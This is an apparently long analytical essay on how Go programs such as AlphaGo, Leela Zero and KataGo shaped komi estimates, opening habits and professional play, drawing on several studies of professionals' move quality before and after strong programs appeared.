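The tool's file gives a komi of 7.5, and its estimates put Black's chance of winning below 50 percent after every first move. *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, which lightvector published in 2020, gives similar estimates from KataGo for the empty board.

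| Rules and komi | Black's win rate |
|---|---|
| Chinese, 7.5 | 41 percent |
| Chinese, 7 | 49 percent |
| Chinese, 6.5 | 56 percent |
| Japanese, 6.5 | 49 percent |

The difference between a komi of 6.5 and 7.5 is large under Chinese rules because the two players' scores normally add up to 361, which makes the margin an odd number. If Black leads by seven points before komi, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5.

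These figures also show roughly what 0.4 percentage points are worth on the board. KataGo's estimate changes by 15 percentage points for one point of komi, so 0.4 would be about 0.03 points. Master's estimate may change less per point. Yakago reported in *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming* that KataGo put White 1.2 points ahead on the empty board with a komi of 7.5. If Master's 47.1 percent represents the same deficit, 0.4 percentage points would be about 0.17 points.

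Komi could still affect which opening a program chooses, because a player who is slightly behind benefits from uncertainty. Suppose two openings both leave Black half a point behind on average, and the final margins follow a bell curve. Black wins 47.5 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 8 points, and 48.0 percent if it is 10. If komi is one point lower, Black is half a point ahead, and the figures become 52.5 and 52.0 percent respectively. The lower komi makes the less variable opening the better one for Black, although neither opening gains more points than before.

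In Uberdude's discussion of the tool, an amateur called jeromie suggested that AlphaGo chose a wider enclosure for Black because Black had to take more risks. Uberdude replied that the differences were small and that the tool left out many alternatives.

Nobody can test this on AlphaGo Zero. According to Silver and colleagues, its network had no input for komi, so it could not have adjusted its openings to a different komi. But komi alone cannot explain the preference for 4-4 points, because the 20-block program also played with a komi of 7.5 and opened on a 3-4 point in half of its published games as Black against AlphaGo Lee.

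The scoring rules may make such choices more arbitrary. KataGo Opening Books' *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* reports that more opening moves are equally good under Chinese-style area scoring than under Japanese rules, and that there is often no sharp boundary between the best moves and slightly worse ones. If the same is true on the full board, a program playing by Chinese rules will often choose between openings that lead to the same result. But the finding may not apply there, because a 9×9 game turns into a tactical fight much sooner.

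### Which habits later players shared

Playing only on 4-4 points was the least widely shared of these habits. AlphaGo Master, the smaller AlphaGo Zero, Leela Zero, KataGo and professionals also played on 3-4 points. Copying the larger AlphaGo Zero's first moves did players no harm, but they had no good reason to stop playing on the 3-4 point.

Later programs also leave corners unfinished, as AlphaGo Zero did, but it is harder to say whether they ignore approaches as often. In 2020, a forum user compared KataGo with one of the teaching tool's main lines, which included the standard answer to a kick, a move that attacks an approaching stone from the corner side. KataGo's first choice was to ignore the kick and start a sequence in another corner, and it rated the standard answer two percentage points lower. KataGo ran only 30,000 simulations, against the tool's 10 million, so the example illustrates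 the habit but doesn't prove that Master was wrong.

AlphaGo's reputation for avoiding pincers came mainly from Master. In the position used for the pincer figure in the table, Black has a stone on Q3 and White approaches at R5. In the 1980s, a pincer at Q8 was a normal reply. Master would leave White's move unanswered and approach the white stone on D17 in the opposite corner. According to Uberdude, a pincer tends to lose the initiative, while approaching D17 stops White from closing off that corner, just as White's approach stopped Black from closing off the other.

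In the same sequence, Master rated another pincer as White's best answer to Black's pincer. Two moves later it still rated a pincer best, though by a smaller margin. Uberdude suspected that White's two corner stones had become heavy by then, which made settling them more reasonable. Bill Spight observed that AlphaGo Zero used pincers more freely than Master and seemed to play more like a human, although only Master's training had started from human games. He cautioned that another AlphaGo Zero, trained from scratch, might have developed a rather different style.

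## What professionals adopted, and what the game records show

Professionals took up the early 3-3 invasion within months of seeing AlphaGo play it, but players can copy a move without getting stronger. Researchers have therefore used strong programs to score hundreds of thousands of professionals' moves, and in one case millions, from before and after AlphaGo. They found a clear improvement, mostly in the opening. Most of the improvement came more than a year after the match against Lee Sedol.

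### Scoring a human move

The three main studies all judge a move by its loss in win rate compared with the program's own choice.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used Leela Zero to score 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. The average move lost 3.49 percentage points of win probability, but the median was 1.68, because a minority of bad mistakes raised the average. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference paper, also used Leela Zero to score the openings of 25,033 games, which took about three months on up to eight graphics processors. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo and covered games dating back to 1950.

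| Study | Games | Judge | Part of the game | Moves scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2020 | Korean, 2014 to March 2020 | Leela Zero | All moves, with a focus on the first 50 | 1.3 million |
| Choi and colleagues, 2021 | International, 2015 to 2019 | Leela Zero | First 30 moves | 751,000 |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | International, 1950 to 2021 | KataGo | First 60 moves | 5.8 million |

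Many professionals trained with Leela Zero, which makes it an imperfect tool for scoring their moves. A player who learned to choose the moves it ranks first would score better, even where other moves were equally good. The improvement also appears when KataGo does the scoring, so this bias is less likely to explain it. The scores are also somewhat related to results. Over roughly the first 150 moves of the Korean games, winners lost 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88.

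The loss does not fall to zero even when a player gets help from a program. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used one to cheat in an online tournament game, and later confessed. Shin and colleagues found that her average loss over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. Some of the remaining loss may come from moves she chose herself, but programs also disagree with one another, so part of the loss in ordinary games may not reflect real mistakes.

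### When the improvement began

By KataGo's estimate, professional openings hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues reached this result by comparing each year with 1950, allowing for differences between individual players.

In their NBER paper, Choi and colleagues compared professionals' play before and after February 2017, when an update gave the Go program Leela a deep-learning method like AlphaGo's. Leela was available to the public, unlike AlphaGo. Before the update, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points per move over the first 30 moves. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less per move, an improvement of about 30 percent.

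The change was gradual. Move quality had been improving by 0.007 points a quarter, and after February 2017 it improved by about 0.12 points a quarter. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) put the largest reduction at 1.3 points in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, the published version of the same study.

Shin and colleagues date the improvement a little later. In the Korean games, the average loss barely changed between the Lee Sedol match in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, then fell markedly. They concluded that professionals had learned little from watching AlphaGo's moves and much more once they could examine how a program chose its moves.

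AlphaGo's published games contained only the moves. With an open program and a tool such as Lizzie, a player can load a finished game at home and see the program's candidate moves, its win rate for each, and the continuations it expects. A player who disagrees can try their own move and see how the program would respond.

The history of the 3-3 invasion fits this explanation. Professionals had adopted it by the spring of 2017, but the average loss of Korean professionals changed little until the autumn. Copying AlphaGo's most famous corner move evidently did not improve the rest of their openings much.

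The dates can't fully separate the two influences, though. Leela's update came weeks after AlphaGo Master's 60 online games. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero the same month Leela Zero appeared, and released its teaching tool in December. Leela Zero was still in training in 2018, so it can't have taught professionals much in October 2017.

South Korea's military service allows a better comparison. Men there have to serve for 18 to 24 months in their twenties or earlier. Players in service can enter at most about one tournament a month and have little chance to study with a powerful computer. Shin and colleagues compared players who spent at least six months in service after the programs appeared with players who were free to use them.

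After October 2017, the players with access improved by 0.278 points per move more than those in service. Between the Lee Sedol match and October 2017, the difference was 0.076 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Service in 2015, before the match, had no clear effect on move quality, so a lack of practice probably does not explain the later difference.

This is good evidence that access mattered, but weaker evidence that open programs mattered more than AlphaGo's games. The two estimates have standard errors of 0.094 and 0.133, so the difference between them is only about 1.2 standard errors if we treat them as independent. Players in service also missed training sessions with colleagues who had been learning from the programs.

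Choi and colleagues also compared countries. Players from China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players from Japan, where there was less interest in Go programs. But the evidence for that lower interest was that AlphaGo had played no major match in Japan and that fewer people there searched for "AlphaGo" on Google. Neither fact shows how many Japanese professionals were using Leela.

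### Which part of the game improved

In the Korean games, the improvement came mostly in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, the average loss after October 2017 was about the same as before AlphaGo. *PGD* (2022), a paper on a large dataset of professional games, also reports that the rate at which professionals chose a program's preferred move rose sharply after 2016 in the first 50 moves and much less later in the game.

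The opening is the easiest part of the game to study in advance, because similar positions keep coming up. Later positions differ from game to game, and the stones interact in more complicated ways. The average loss in the Korean games was highest in the middle game, so players had the most room to improve there.

Professionals may have improved in the middle game more than the win rates show. The win-rate curve is S-shaped, so a mistake lowers a player's win rate most when the game is close. If β in that curve is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, a one-point mistake lowers the win rate by 5 percentage points in an even game, but by only 2.3 for a player who is ten points ahead. If both players now open well, more games will be close when the middle game begins, and the same mistakes will look worse when measured by win rate.

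Measuring the loss in points would avoid this problem. *PGD* reports that the average loss in points also fell quickly after AlphaGo, but better openings alone could have caused that. Comparing the average loss in points over moves 51 to 140 before and after 2017 would be more useful.

### Did players only memorise openings?

The improvement could simply mean that professionals learned the programs' openings by heart. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

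About 40 percent of all moves matched KataGo's choice. The remaining 60 percent showed a similar improvement after 2016, so players were choosing better moves even when their choices differed from KataGo's.

But players could still have memorised some of those moves. Professionals in 2018 learned from other programs and earlier versions, which often ranked different moves first. If a player memorised Leela Zero's first choice and KataGo ranked it second by a tenth of a point, the move would count as different from KataGo's and still get an excellent score.

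Players also chose better moves later in the game, from move 21 to move 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games differed from every earlier game in the database, so players could not have memorised the whole position. Their responses also improved when an opponent had just played a move other than KataGo's choice.

These results make it unlikely that professionals were reciting whole openings from memory, but they don't rule out memorised joseki (standard corner sequences). A player can use a familiar joseki at move 35 on a new board, and an opponent who doesn't play KataGo's first choice may still be following a joseki both players know. A stricter test would exclude every move that belongs to a corner sequence from the programs' games and score only the rest.

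Shin and colleagues also examined the first move in each game that made its sequence different from all earlier games in the database. After 2016 these moves came earlier than expected from the previous trend, and they were also better.

| Type of move | Improvement after AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First new move of a game | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0.60 |

Before strong Go programs appeared, a game's first departure from known play was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was only 0.09 points worse.

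The programs might have invented these moves before humans played them. To check, the researchers added 600,000 program moves to the records from before 2016, and the trend in novelty hardly changed. This check is fairly weak because, at 60 moves per game, the added moves represent about 10,000 games, a small sample of the openings that players could have seen while studying.

Memorisation probably explains part of the improvement, but a memorised joseki only helps a player who knows when to play it. For example, the right side to block after a 3-3 invasion can depend on the rest of the board. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement or just accompanied it.

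### Fewer joseki on more varied boards

Professionals departed from previously played games earlier, but they also played the same corner sequences more often. In the joseki study by Choi and colleagues, the four most common eight-move sequences made up 8 to 13 percent of the total for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 percent after strong programs became public.

A broader measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the sequences' shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of equally common sequences that would produce the same concentration, which fell from about 200 to about 20.

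The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8 percent of the sequences begun by players in the top tenth of the rankings, and 52.6 percent of those begun by players in the bottom tenth. Players also spent less time on these sequences and more on later moves, as one would expect if they had prepared them at home.

This is consistent with the increase in novelty, because professionals can abandon old openings and still all choose the same new ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty, which is how far one work departs from earlier ones, from diversity, which is how much the works in a group differ from each other.

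A few joseki can also produce many different board positions. Suppose players use only five sequences, each of which can face in two directions. That gives ten possibilities in each corner and 10,000 combinations across the four corners, before anyone has played on the sides. A game can therefore be new by move 20 even if each corner is familiar.

Beheim found much less change because his main measure of diversity covers only the first two moves. He converted the frequencies of these opening pairs into an effective number, the number of equally common openings that would give the same diversity. Across 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, players used 256 different pairs, with rotated and mirrored versions counted as one, but the effective number was 11.1.

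By this measure, diversity was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and rose moderately when strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace later returned to its earlier level. Black still usually starts on a 4-4 or 3-4 point, so a study of the first two moves would miss most of what happened later in the corners. However, Beheim found fewer common continuations after both players opened on adjacent 4-4 points, which fits the joseki results better.

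Youngblood and colleagues use Beheim's study to warn against blaming AI for convergence. Diversity in the first two moves peaked in the early 1980s and declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. This merging explains that decline well, but it is a weaker explanation for joseki, because their concentration was low and stable until 2017 and then roughly tripled. Closer contact between players may have helped the new sequences spread, but the timing suggests that programs were the main reason players chose them.

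### More unsettled positions

Shared joseki have not made the rest of the game simpler. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026.

The researchers had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random and looked at how the predictions changed. If the stone changed the prospects of two groups, they linked those groups, giving the link more weight if the groups were close together. They repeated this with many random stones to build a network of groups and contested areas. They summarized the network with a single number they call tension, which is high when many parts are strongly linked, so that a player can't settle one area without affecting others.

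Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose faster after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stayed above its earlier level. Tension in modern professionals' games was close to that in Leela Zero's, which was slightly higher around the middle of the game. This suggests players have become more willing to leave several areas unfinished, as AlphaGo often did.

The increase began about eight years before the Lee Sedol match, though, so AlphaGo can't have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone. But Choi and colleagues give these programs Elo ratings below 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. A change in human fashion seems at least as likely an explanation.

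Higher tension also doesn't necessarily mean better play. Random moves produce even more of it for most of the game, and beginners have higher tension than strong players because they leave weak groups everywhere. The skill lies in managing the extra complications. In evenly balanced positions, human error rates still rise steadily through the late middle game, while those of the strongest programs seem to stay low. If professionals now face harder positions without making more mistakes, they may have improved in the middle game even though their average loss has not changed.

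### Studying with a program that does not explain itself

Before strong Go programs existed, professionals reviewed games together and relied on the judgement of the strongest player in the room. They now train every day with programs such as KataGo, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Fans and players complain that openings have become repetitive and that professionals copy recommended moves instead of developing a style.

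Digital Watch reports that Shin Jinseo chooses the program's move more than 37 percent of the time. That rate alone is not evidence of copying, because a strong player will often find the same move independently. About 40 percent of the professional moves in the 2023 study matched KataGo's choice, and many of those moves came from games played before strong programs existed. The two figures may, however, cover different parts of the game and rely on different searches.

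Professionals who copy a program's move may not know why it is good. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, doubts that even the best players have worked out "the general principles behind AI moves", according to *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. This matters most when the opponent leaves the expected sequence, because a player who knows the moves but not the reasons for them may not know how to punish the change.

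Shin and colleagues credit the improvement to professionals seeing a program's reasoning, while Choi and colleagues emphasise that the programs give no explanation. Both are partly right. A player can try a move in KataGo and see win rates and continuations in seconds. But KataGo can't show which general idea connects that position with the next one, so the player has to find it by comparing many examples.

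Choi and colleagues found that professionals at every level improved their moves, with weaker players improving the most. The strongest players had less room to improve their average move quality because they already made fewer mistakes. But they moved further towards the new joseki, possibly because they could handle the positions that follow.

In the 2021 version of the study, players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points per move more than older players, and teenagers gained the most. Programs may have especially helped professionals who lacked access to the strongest training partners. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* describes how programs have helped female players by giving them direct access to strong advice. One of them said that seeing analysis of leading men's games made her realise that they made mistakes too.

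DeepMind's David Silver described the improvement mainly as humans adopting new discoveries. In a comment to Scientific American on the 2023 study, he said it was amazing how quickly players had incorporated them into their play. David Wu thinks the new openings are less important than the fast, consistent feedback players get on their mistakes. He argues that a small advantage in the opening matters between top programs, but humans gain and lose much more later in the game.

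The scores give some support to Wu's point about the size of the opening gains. A player makes about 15 of the first 30 moves, so an improvement of 0.756 points per move adds up to about 11 points of win rate. In the Korean games, winners lost 0.45 points less per move than losers over about 75 moves each, which adds up to 34 points. These sums are rough, because they come from different sets of games and losses in win rate don't add up exactly. Still, they suggest that even a large improvement in the opening leaves most of the game to be decided.

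Some evidence also supports the value of feedback. Choi and colleagues found that players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer mistakes of 10 points or more per game, and that their worst mistake became 4 to 7 points smaller. The delay until players had programs of their own is also consistent with this explanation, since AlphaGo's games offered new moves but no feedback. But feedback should help in every part of the game, and by March 2020 the Korean records showed little improvement after move 50. Either feedback takes longer to work in that part of the game, or the win rates don't capture all of the progress. Wu's view is plausible, but the published studies have not confirmed it.

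By the standards of later programs, the human was already doing very badly by the end of the opening in many of AlphaGo Master's 60 games against professionals. Wu also expects that this would happen less often if professionals played the same program today.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin Jinseo's three games against KataGo in July 2026 came close to such a test, except that Shin received a two-stone handicap. In Lantz's interview, Nate Morse called it the first match between the top human and a program that everyone knew to be superhuman. When Ke Jie played AlphaGo in 2017, people were less sure how large the gap was.

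Shin lost the first game after an unexpected approach at move 3 upset his preparation. The loss shows the risk of relying on prepared openings, since a program can leave them almost immediately without playing a bad move. He recovered and won the next two games.

The result is therefore impressive, and it shows that the program's superiority is limited. With roughly one extra move at the start, the best human player can beat a program that he would have almost no chance against in an even game. The gap is much smaller than the old Elo comparisons might suggest to someone who thinks they mean that human moves are generally poor.

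The handicap makes it hard to draw conclusions about an even game, because both sides would play differently if they started level. A player with a large lead can simplify and give up points for safety, while a program that is behind has to look for complications. Shin gave up only part of his head start in the last game, but he would not necessarily lose an even game by the same number of points.

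The handicap also made the match a poor test of the openings that professionals learned from AlphaGo. With two black stones already on the board, KataGo has to take risks it would avoid in an even game, and many of the usual choices no longer apply. Its strange approach at move 3 may have been a good way to create chances from behind, but that would not make it a good move in a normal opening.

Three games are also too few to measure Shin's chances precisely. A player with a 30 percent chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22 percent of the time. Since nobody played a comparable match before 2016, we can't tell from the result how much of Shin's strength came from studying with programs. To measure that, professionals would need to play many games against the same fixed version of KataGo, with the same handicap and time limits, and repeat the match some years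 later.
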